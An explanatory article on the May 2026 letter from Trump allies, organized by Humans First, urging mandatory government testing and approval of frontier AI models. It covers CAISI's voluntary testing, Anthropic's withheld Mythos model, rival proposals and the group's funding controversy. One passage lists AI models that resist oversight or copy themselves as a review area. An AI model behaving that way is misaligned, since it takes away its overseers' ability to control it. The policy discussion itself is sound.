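# The May 2026 letter from Trump allies asking for government approval of frontier AI models

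## Background: AI oversight in Washington in spring 2026

In May 2026, more than 60 supporters of President Donald Trump signed an open letter urging him to have the government test and approve powerful artificial intelligence models before companies release them. Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) that Humans First, a conservative group, organized the letter and that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, signed it. No American law required such approval at the time. The federal government tested some models by agreement with their developers, but its testers had no power to stop a release.

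The letter came from within Trump's coalition, known as MAGA after his slogan "Make America Great Again". The coalition includes populists like Bannon, religious conservatives, and wealthy technology investors such as David Sacks and Elon Musk. The investors admire Trump for removing regulations, while many of the religious conservatives, according to Kahn, view AI as a kind of "false god".

### Frontier models and what counts as a release

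A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and it may be ordinary a year later. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write an essay, debug a program or plan an experiment. Few companies build frontier models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and says that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build them.

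Developers release AI models in several ways. The most cautious is to choose which organizations may use the model. Amazon's cloud business offered Claude Mythos Preview this way in April 2026, as a "gated research preview" (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026). More commonly, a company sells access to anyone who pays, through an app or a connection for programmers. The model stays on computers run by the developer or a cloud provider, so the developer can watch for misuse, add filters, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. A developer can also publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. A government check that comes a week late can still be acted on if the model is a paid service, but it is worthless if the weights are already public.

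A company also uses its models internally before any of this happens. Anthropic opened an early version of its Mythos model to its own staff on February 24, 2026, six weeks before it announced the model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement. The company first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, because it was worried about damage to its internal systems. A rule that applies only at release would not cover that period.

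### Testing, auditing and approval

People who want the government to "vet" AI models may mean quite different things by it. One is testing, which measures what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might record how far a model gets when asked to break into a practice computer network. Somebody else then has to decide what to do with the results.

In an audit, an outside examiner checks whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether its safeguards exist and work. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier companies to hire a government-licensed auditor, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The draft would not require a license for the model itself, and companies would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

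Under an approval, or licensing, system, a company may not release a model until a public authority permits it. Such a system would normally include tests, but it also needs a passing standard set in advance and a penalty for companies that release models without permission. Testing alone can become close to licensing, even without a law requiring approval, if officials test every important model before release and companies come to feel that they cannot proceed over an official's objection.

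### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The president can use one to direct what agencies study and buy, whom they consult, and how they use the powers Congress has already given them. An executive order does not by itself create new powers over private companies, so the president needs authority from a statute to bind them.

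President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of systems that posed serious risks to national security, the economy or public health to share their safety test results with the government before release. They did not need the government's permission to release the systems. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defense. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in 2025, as Shepardson, Alper and Shah noted in *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports* (2026).

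Congress had done little to regulate AI. As of June 2025, it had passed no law giving any agency broad authority over the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, a report on the order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, states the usual view that any regulations would have to come from Congress. How far older statutes apply to AI is a harder legal question.

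### The testing that already existed

In spring 2026, the government's main tester of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration had set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 and shifted its focus more toward AI's commercial potential, while keeping its job of evaluating safety and vulnerabilities, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

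The office works through agreements with AI companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, as MeriTalk noted in *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. These gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that they did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not include the other frontier companies. On May 5, 2026, the office signed agreements with three of those companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Musk's AI company).

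NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. A company hands over a model before public release, often in a version with its safeguards weakened or removed. A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and the testers want to assess that ability as well as the refusal. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow work in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

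Companies decide whether to act on CAISI's findings. NIST writes that the agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", and Transformer observes that no law obliges AI companies or the rest of the federal government to listen to CAISI's experts. A company could put a model on sale the day after CAISI found something alarming in it.

CAISI also had little money. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, part of it a loan from another federal fund. The British government's equivalent, the AI Security Institute, had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer counts CAISI's staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Kahn is more reserved, cautioning that they did not necessarily have the access to classified information or the advanced cyber skills found in parts of the national security establishment. The classified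 testing allowed under the May agreements might narrow that gap if CAISI got the staff and clearances to do it.

The office also had little protection from politics. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of that company was part of the reason. His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Less than a week after the May agreements, the Commerce Department removed their details from its website, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department gave no explanation, and the testing continued.

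### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that, for computer security reasons, it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that, when instructed to, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not set out to build this ability, which the paper attributes to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This complicates regulation by intended purpose, because a developer may learn what its model can do only by testing it.

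Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its product sound formidable, and critics accused it of hype. But in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also found a step up over earlier models. Holding back a finished model entirely was rare. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi could name only one precedent, OpenAI's GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless.

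No official ordered Anthropic to hold the model back. Government bodies were among the outside groups that tested it beforehand, but the company made the decision. According to Anthropic, even its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it follows on catastrophic risks, did not require the company to withhold the model. The public's main protection from what Anthropic called a severe danger was therefore one company's judgment. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

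In the meantime, Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos so they could find and repair flaws before similar models reached attackers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 further organizations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay. Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* reports that a small group in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

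This was awkward for the White House, which was in the middle of a fight with Anthropic. The company had refused to give the military unconditional use of its models. In response, the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, a designation usually kept for foreign adversaries, and in February Trump told the government to stop using its technology. Anthropic went to court. By mid-April officials were nonetheless discussing how federal agencies might use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

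At the end of that month Anthropic proposed giving access to about 70 more companies and organizations, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The administration said no. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) reports that the administration cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing down the government's own use. The second concern was more about the government's access than about public safety. Anthropic rejected that concern, telling reporters that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios's *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

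According to Lowenkron and Anderson, officials told Anthropic in private conversations that they disagreed with its plan. The wider rollout was still delayed. Kahn called the arrangement "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and pointed out that the government did not scrutinize OpenAI's program for trusted users in the same way, even though GPT-5.5 was almost as capable. The refusal lasted about five weeks. On June 2, after what Anthropic described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government, the company extended access to about 150 new organizations in more than 15 countries, twice the number of organizations the White House had turned down.

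By then the debate had widened from one model to all of them. On May 4 the *New York Times* reported that Trump, whose administration had urged a hands-off approach to AI, was considering government review of new models before release. His aides disagreed about how far to go. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the options included a formal government review, while some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. The aides settled on voluntary testing and drafted an executive order. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing. The Humans First letter, which asked for government approval as well as testing, appeared that week.

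## What the letter says and what it asks for

Humans First sent the letter to Trump on Friday, May 15, 2026, according to *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, a report on the website of the Baltimore radio station WCBM. Axios made the letter public on Monday, May 18, in *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, which linked to the text. Bannon, who had been warning his podcast audience about AI and jobs for more than a year, told Axios that the letter "takes us next level", because it named something the government had to do.

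### The argument

The case for approval goes roughly like this:

1. AI now extends "far beyond simple chatbots used for homework help or internet searches".
2. The most powerful models can do grave harm, or soon will be able to.
3. The companies that build them cannot police themselves.
4. The government already controls other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear materials and aircraft.
5. The president should therefore order mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before anyone deploys them.

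Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes the letter's passage on possible harms to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, financial systems, elections, biosecurity and the military. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the signatories also argue that people already use AI for sophisticated cyberattacks, targeted disinformation and automated fraud, and that the next generation of models will bring risks on a different scale.

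The letter's central claim is that the most powerful AI systems "can now, or soon will be able to" help design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. It does not say which of these three things models could already do in May 2026 and which the signatories expected later. The distinction matters for policy because a present danger justifies an emergency order more easily than a forecast does.

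The remedy is also poorly suited to some of the harms. WCBM reports that the letter warns of threats to children, workers and the American "way of life" as well as to security. Testers can check before release whether a model helps with a cyberattack. It is hard to see how they could protect workers, because a model could pass every security test and still put people out of work by doing their jobs well. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM it remained to be seen which item on this "laundry list" would resonate most with conservatives.

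The signatories are blunter about the companies, writing, "We know that we cannot trust these companies to police themselves" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*, 2026). They say some of the largest AI firms are racing to build more powerful systems with little accountability. The Decoder reports a further complaint, that certain companies have talked publicly about offering their best models to countries whose values differ from America's.

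Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos looks like a counterexample, since the company policed itself at some cost in sales. But the signatories can reasonably reply that Anthropic could have decided otherwise, and that its competitors still can. One sentence in the letter makes this point without assuming bad faith: "No private corporation should have unilateral authority" to deploy technology that could profoundly affect national security without meaningful evaluation and safeguards.

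Even if all of this is right, it shows only that outside oversight is needed. Congress could make companies publish their test results, or pay for the damage their models do, without requiring anyone's permission for a release. The case for requiring permission therefore depends on the comparison with other industries. "Nuclear materials are strictly controlled. Aviation systems undergo rigorous certification," the signatories write, and they want "the same seriousness and care" for the most powerful AI. That phrase doesn't specify a procedure, so a person could accept the comparison and still doubt that certification, which works for aircraft, would work for AI models.

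The Future of Life Institute (2026), a think tank that has campaigned for AI regulation for years, made a similar comparison on May 5, ten days before Humans First sent its letter. It likened pre-release review to oversight of aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, said that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", and called for a review process "with real teeth". Jason Van Beek of the institute signed the Humans First letter.

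The passages of the May letter that news outlets quoted compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, then ask for testing and approval. Inspectors and auditors are a familiar part of both industries, but the passages don't mention an outside examiner who would check an AI developer's records, its safeguards or its compliance with its own promises. But a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) signed with other advocacy groups, says, "Auditing of AI models must be both mandatory and conducted independently." Its signers include the Future of Life Institute and two more organizations whose people had signed in May, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Institute for Family Studies.

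### Four words, one veto

The request is one sentence long. The signatories back "proposed policies" that would subject potentially dangerous frontier models to "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before deployment. The first three terms mean nearly the same thing, but government approval is a separate requirement.

AI researchers often use "evaluation" to mean testing, as CAISI does. At most, the word adds a judgment of what the results mean, such as whether a model that finds software flaws gives attackers much that they did not already have. "Vetting" comes closer to a decision, since it suggests a search for reasons to say no. But an employer still decides whether to hire an applicant after a background check, and in AI the decision would stay with the company unless the law gave it to somebody else.

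Of the four steps the letter asks for, only approval lets a government official stop a release. The letter attaches the word "government" only to that step, so its wording would allow companies or private laboratories to do the testing and an agency to make the decision.

Mandatory testing would force a developer to hand over its model, which no company had to do in May 2026, but not to act on the results. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed one such proposal, a framework for frontier AI built around a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release. The evaluator "cannot block deployment", and if CAISI misses its deadline the developer may go ahead. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Such a framework would satisfy most of the Humans First sentence but leave out the government approval that Bannon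 wanted. He told Axios that there must be "mandatory testing and government approval", naming the two separately.

Much of the press coverage blurred the difference between testing and approval. Gizmodo's headline has Bannon asking Trump to "review" new models, and The Decoder describes a call for mandatory safety testing. An AFP report in The Standard, *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*, says that the signatories wanted a decree requiring government testing before release. None of these is false, but a reader could conclude that the letter asked for a somewhat stricter version of what CAISI was already doing. Approval was the sticking point inside the administration. Axios reported that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval of models.

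The phrase "proposed policies" is also vague, because several proposals were circulating that month. According to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), one plan would have required the Pentagon to test the safety of models used by federal, state and local governments. A company whose model failed could presumably still have sold it to other customers. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump* mentions a stronger option, an order to block the release of models that the administration deemed unsafe. Only this option resembles what the signatories wanted. By May 20 it was clear that they would not get it right away, because Reuters' *Trump Weighs AI Oversight Order As MAGA Allies Sound Alarm* reported that Trump was about to sign an order setting up a voluntary framework, which would not have required companies to get government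 approval.

### Regulation as "America First"

Trump's aides mostly argued that the United States would beat China by keeping regulation light, and Trump agreed. Humans First had to ask him for one of the strictest rules available, and it used his own vocabulary to do so. In the letter, "America First" stands for "American strength, American security, and the protection of our people". The signatories agree that America should lead the world in AI innovation, and ask that the innovation be responsible. They never criticize Trump, and they present mandatory approval as an example of the "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" he has already shown.

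The letter criticizes the heads of the AI companies without naming them. It says America did not become great by allowing "unelected elites to experiment on the public without safeguards or accountability". American populists have more often used such language against civil servants and international bodies, who use public power without having won a vote. Applying it to executives treats the release of a powerful model as an act of government that a private person should not be able to perform on his own authority. The complaint about sales to countries with different values adds to this criticism by portraying the companies as unreliable patriots.

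One obvious objection is that the officials who approved or rejected models would be unelected too. The signatories could answer that those officials work for an elected president, while a chief executive works for shareholders, but that may not reassure conservatives who distrust federal agencies. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, put the case more simply when she told AFP that there are "more regulations on a ham sandwich" in New York or Washington than on AI. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reported in October that her group had issued a platform called "America First AI Policy".

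### What the letter leaves open

The quoted passages leave open almost all the questions an official would face on the first day of an approval system, though an open letter isn't expected to be as detailed as a draft regulation.

The first problem is deciding which models need approval. The signatories limit their request to "potentially dangerous" frontier systems, so The Daily Beast overstates it when it writes that they want the government to vet all AI models. But a developer may learn how dangerous a model is only by testing it, as happened with Mythos, which makes the limit close to circular. A workable rule needs a criterion that officials can check beforehand, such as the cost of training or the size of the developer. It also needs a standard for passing. Almost any capable model can give a criminal some help, so the agency would have to decide how much help to allow.

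The signatories do not say which agency should approve models. CAISI had the testing agreements and the Pentagon had a role in one of the plans under discussion, but the two would probably look for different things. The signatories also do not set a deadline for the agency's decision. The length of a deadline matters less than what happens if the agency misses it. If a model must wait for an answer, the agency can block it by doing nothing, whereas automatic approval means an understaffed agency will approve models it has never examined.

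The letter proposes no penalty for a company that releases a model without permission, and no way for a company to appeal if the government refuses. The lack of an appeal mattered in May 2026 because the administration was in court with Anthropic, and an official with an unreviewable veto could have used it against a company over an unrelated dispute.

The letter makes no separate provision for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The case for approval before release is strongest for these models because nobody can recall them once they are published, but an approval rule is also easiest to get around for them. Users can remove the safeguards from an approved model, and a presidential order would do little to stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights that Americans then download.

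The signatories warn that dangerous systems could be "released publicly, or used by the companies themselves", but their request may not cover internal use. They ask for approval before systems are "deployed", which can mean offered to customers or used by anyone, including the company's own staff. On the narrower reading, Anthropic's staff could have worked with Mythos for six weeks without breaking the rule. The September letter to the Senate explicitly covers internal use by asking for examination before models are deployed "both internally and externally".

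### A more detailed proposal from the same month

On May 11, four days before Humans First wrote to Trump, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), sent him more practical recommendations for a review system. Carson copied Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and three other senior officials. He praised the administration's reported plan to screen frontier models and then addressed the design choices one by one.

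Carson would select developers rather than models. The review would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the previous twelve months, and any frontier developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue from AI. Affiliates would count together, so a company could not avoid review by splitting itself up. Carson argues that a threshold based on the model alone would soon be out of date, because a system's abilities now come partly from the computing power behind it and from its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. His version is easy to check and exempts small firms, but it would miss a small firm that turned somebody else's open-weight model into something dangerous.

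The reviewers would look at cyber capabilities, as the administration already intended, and at chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Carson lists other areas to consider, including models that resist oversight or copy themselves, and "high impact internal deployment". CAISI would at least give technical advice until Congress created a dedicated agency. Independent researchers and academics would take part alongside company experts.

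ARI proposes more modest enforcement than Humans First. Carson suggests that the government award federal contracts only to developers that have completed the evaluation and received "a greenlight for release". He would also use the Defense Production Act to make companies report on cyber and weapons risks. Both measures could start quickly, but a reporting duty does not stop a release, and a developer willing to give up federal contracts could release a model without the green light. Carson would rely on Congress for civil penalties and a permanent enforcement office. Humans First wanted a presidential order creating a veto over every potentially dangerous frontier model.

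ARI also did more to guard against government abuse of the system. Reviewers would have to step aside if their part of the government was in a lawsuit, contract dispute or enforcement action against the company under review. This rule would have applied immediately to the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government would publish its methods and findings, except for trade secrets and dangerous details. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, could audit the regulators, but these audits would not cover the AI companies. Carson also asked the Commerce Department to explore a market for independent checks on developers.

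Carson's letter leaves the passing standard to CAISI and NIST, and gives no deadline, route of appeal or rule for open-weight models. Unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos even though Anthropic never put the model on general sale, so Carson called pre-release gates "necessary but insufficient" and proposed that companies report serious incidents whether or not they had released the model involved. He also warned Trump that the next administration could easily reverse an executive order, and urged him to have Congress write the system into law.

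## Humans First and the people who signed

Humans First was about four months old when it sent the letter, and it had called itself conservative for only about four weeks. It began as a project of an AI safety nonprofit that wanted to reach Americans of both parties. Opponents on the right have cited this history to argue that liberal donors, not Trump's voters, are behind the demand for government approval.

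### From a slogan to a conservative group

The name came from Joe Allen, the subject of Hadas Gold's CNN profile *This anti-AI evangelist is growing more popular*. Allen used to rig lights and sound for concerts. When the pandemic ended that work, he traveled the country writing about the dangers of technology, and eventually became a correspondent on Bannon's podcast, *War Room*. He mainly opposes transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond the ordinary human condition. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, he thinks this belief is common among Silicon Valley's leaders and should trouble Christians in particular, because it ranks human invention above God's creation. By May 2025 he was summing up his position as "Humans First".

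That year Allen met Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, the executive director and managing director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). CAIS is a private nonprofit that does technical and policy research and has a lobbying arm. It is separate from CAISI, the government's testing office. Allen says talks about founding a group began that summer.

Allen was an odd partner for the people he calls "doomers", who expect AI to ruin humanity and have never convinced him that it will. But he found their warnings compelling enough to build a popular movement on, even if they were exaggerated. He and the doomers agreed that conservatives would be persuaded if somebody explained the issue to them.

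In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the organization in California. Two months later they incorporated a companion lobbying entity, according to The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*. CAIS also gave the group an initial loan, which it was supposed to repay from individual donations. The Dossier complains that the group's website did not mention its founders. But when a reporter for the newsletter Spitfire News asked about funding in March, an organizer said that CAIS had incubated the group and that it had since become independent.

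Humans First launched publicly that month as a nonpartisan movement. Kremer ran its conservative wing, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, ran the other. The group had held nine town halls by mid-March. In Florida it campaigned for Governor Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights, which would, among other things, require a parent's consent for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Kremer led a delegation to the office of the state's House speaker, who was refusing to hold a vote on the bill.

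The New York town hall took place on March 17 in a church on the Upper West Side. In its notice for the event, Humans First wrote that ordinary Americans had been "told to accept the consequences without having a say". More than fifty people came and heard three organizers, all with backgrounds on the left. Allen sat in a back corner and did not speak.

The experiment ended a month later. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group relaunched in April as an organization of "grassroots conservatives", with Kremer as chair. She said in the press release that the billionaires who had thrown Trump off social media now wanted to develop dangerous AI without restraint.

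Kremer says the change was practical. The left and the right have different vocabularies and work in different ways, she told the newspaper, and "it just wasn't going to work". People in a movement also have to trust its leaders, which is harder when those leaders have official ties to the other side. Transformer thinks that attacks by accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and see most regulation as harmful delay, also played a significant role. Several of them had influence with Trump, who tends to distrust groups that are friendly with Democrats. Both explanations could be true, since Kremer could hardly keep a conservative audience's trust while well-connected conservatives were calling her group a liberal project.

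Allen, who valued having no political home, left over the split. He said that if nonpartisanship was a pipe dream, he had "never been too shy about hitting the pipe". McCoy worked on turning the left wing into a separate organization and then left too. The separation was still unfinished in August.

### Kremer and her staff

In 2009 Kremer organized some of the earliest protests of the Tea Party, a conservative movement against government spending and taxes, and she later chaired the group that ran its national bus tours. During Trump's first campaign and term she founded several organizations to support him, including Women for Trump and Women for America First.

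After Trump lost the 2020 election, Women for America First joined the effort to keep him in office. It ran a bus tour that ended in Washington on January 6, 2021. Kremer helped obtain the permit for that day's rally near the White House and spoke there. She did not take part in the attack on the Capitol that followed.

She had also been among the first to promote the false theory that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. Chris Barron, the spokesman for Humans First, objects to calling her views on the origins of COVID and on "voting irregularities in 2020" "conspiracy theories".

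Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organizer who now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, signed the May letter alongside Kremer. CAIS staff had asked him and others in AI safety who could lead the conservative half of the new group, and he suggested her at the start of 2026. She had already met Allen in December. Tom Gaitens, an adviser to Humans First, also helped recruit her. Steinhauser, who told Transformer that Kremer is "a woman of action," valued her ability to bring out large crowds and handle the press.

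The AI safety movement looked for a conservative organizer and found Kremer, but her interest in the cause may still be sincere. She told the Washington Examiner that she had read more and more stories about chatbots manipulating children and AI helping adults commit crimes or kill themselves. In a *New York Times* story carried by the Miami Herald, she blamed the "monster of social media" and the failure to regulate it. These concerns differ from the letter's main reasons for requiring approval, which are bioweapons and infrastructure attacks, but they are familiar to many parents.

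After the relaunch, the group took on six advisers and staff, mostly from Trump's political world. Barron had spoken for Trump's 2016 campaign in the media. Gaitens had been a Trump delegate, and Ken Mayo had directed field operations for Trump in the Florida primary. Sarah Makin had been a senior adviser in the first Trump White House. Cathy Latham, the Texas director, had signed alternate ballots certifying that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

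### Sixty people, not sixty groups

Individuals, not organizations, signed the letter. Axios counted more than 60 "loyal allies", and the Washington Examiner, which obtained its own copy, wrote of more than 60 people. The confusion probably comes from reports like the one in The Decoder, which describes a coalition of conservative organizations. The signatories it lists are all people, and although most are identified by where they work, that does not commit their employers to the letter.

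Reports differ on the exact number of signatories. WCBM says that Bannon "and 60 others" signed, which makes 61, while Gizmodo reports more than 60 signatories besides Bannon.

They fall roughly into four types:

- Political organizers and media figures, including Bannon, Kremer and Ryan Girdusky, the founder of a right-wing political committee called the 1776 Project PAC. Regional activists from the MAGA movement also belong here.
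- People who work on AI risk for a living, namely Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute.
- Conservative intellectuals, including Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico.
- Church leaders, around three dozen of them.

If WCBM's figures are right, church leaders made up more than half of the list, so headlines about a MAGA revolt are slightly misleading about who signed. Bannon and Kremer were the best-known signatories. None of the signatories whom the press named held federal office.

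The signatories also wanted different things from AI policy. Miller told a conference of national conservatives in 2025 that the world should shut down all development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. For him, an approval system would be a modest first step. Toscano's work centers on families and children. Because the letter asked only for approval of "potentially dangerous" models, they could all sign it without agreeing on how far AI should go.

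Daniel Schiff, the Purdue policy scientist, doubted that the letter by itself would change much. He was more interested in the coalition. He told WCBM that it was organizing in the states, had money, and could fund candidates and "talk to church groups".

### Why so many pastors signed

Pastors signed the letter, though none of the passages that news outlets quoted from it makes a religious argument. Events of the previous year explain much of why they signed.

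On May 21, 2025, evangelical ministers Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sent Trump an open letter about AI. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Rodriguez, who heads a national network of Hispanic churches, had spoken at his 2017 inauguration. About a week later, Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders among the signers. The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) page includes the full text and lists Doug Clay, the general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, among the signatories.

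The ministers addressed Trump as "the AI President" and told him that divine providence had chosen him to guide the technology. They said twice that they wanted America to win the AI race, but they did not want victory "at any cost". They favored powerful tools that cure diseases and opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked only that Trump convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, and include people of faith and ethicists who would consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not ask for mandatory testing or a government veto.

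The Future of Life Institute, where Van Beek works, was involved in this letter. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the institute's representatives shared the letter with journalists, and sees it as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups.

Those ties grew quickly. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) describes the Faith Family Technology network, a weekly gathering that Toscano runs with Brad Littlejohn. Its members wrote and circulated letters from faith leaders against federal attempts to override state AI laws. They also kept a back channel to the team behind Bannon's show, *War Room*. In November 2025, 43 faith leaders wrote to Congress about overriding state AI laws. So church leaders were already used to signing letters about AI when Humans First sought signatures.

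The network also reached beyond the right. The Future of Life Institute brought church leaders, union officials and MAGA figures together in New Orleans, as described in the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, an article first published by The Verge. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a short statement of principles backed by the Institute for Family Studies and Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders, among others. Bannon also signed it, according to The Dossier.

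Allen had been speaking in churches, and in March 2026 he addressed several hundred people at First Baptist Church in Dallas, one of the country's best-known megachurches, whose pastor is a longtime Trump ally. Hadas Gold reports that he said the "tech elite" meant to replace God with a "religion of AI". Elizabeth Gomez Crocker, who described herself as "Trumpy", told Gold that she wanted AI development to slow down because she worried about jobs.

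The pastors had religious and pastoral concerns about AI that did not originate with AI safety groups. Michael Grayston, a pastor near Austin, told Chow that he feared teenagers would confide in an AI companion instead of a friend and become more and more isolated. Other Christians objected to executives who talk about building something like a god, or to the idea that machines should make human work unnecessary. The Future of Life Institute and Toscano's network gave people with these concerns letters to sign and reporters to talk to.

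In a year, the demands went from an advisory council in the 2025 letter to compulsory government approval in the 2026 letter. The 2025 letter does not show that the same pastors signed in 2026. Littlejohn told Chow that the mood changed partly because many conservative Christians had cared about Trump winning the fight against censorship, and only later realized that "the really big battle was coming over AI".

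### The charge that Humans First is a front

Critics call Humans First "astroturf", a campaign that wealthy interests pay for and present as a popular movement. Jordan Schachtel makes this case in his publication, The Dossier, calling the group a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists built to promote their program to conservatives. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and it has long been a major source of funding for AI safety work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, one of the movement's largest donors, funds Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy.

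Much of Schachtel's account of the group's origin is correct. CAIS employees incorporated the group, and CAIS lent it money. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy gave CAIS more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024; Schachtel puts the total above $12 million. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which is a reason for some caution, but its article includes several facts that Humans First would probably have preferred to keep private.

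Kremer told the Washington Examiner in May that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years, that Humans First had separated from CAIS before she joined, and that "We have not taken any money from him." She acknowledged to Transformer that the group had still not repaid its loan from CAIS by August. She planned to speed up fundraising and repay it over the following months, but declined to say how much it was. The group did not answer when asked whether it had other funders.

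Her statement about Moskovitz may be literally true, since CAIS could have made the loan from other money and nobody has traced it to him. But Humans First took money from an organization that his foundation had supported heavily, and the loan would amount to a gift if it were never repaid. Its size also matters. A few thousand dollars for filing fees would be trivial, but if the loan paid for the group's first six months, Kremer's independence would depend on CAIS's willingness to wait for repayment.

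The claim of an earlier separation is weaker. Humans First was its own legal entity from January, but if The Dossier's dates are right, Zhang and Agarwal were incorporating its lobbying arm around March. Kremer was already campaigning for the group in Florida in March.

The second piece of evidence is Humans First's use of Action Network, an online platform for organizing and fundraising. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a right-wing watchdog of nonprofits, noticed it in June. *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien's article for the conservative Daily Wire, pointed out that Action Network markets itself as a tool for progressives and limits access to left-wing causes. Berrien found it hard to imagine a truly conservative group choosing the platform or qualifying to use it.

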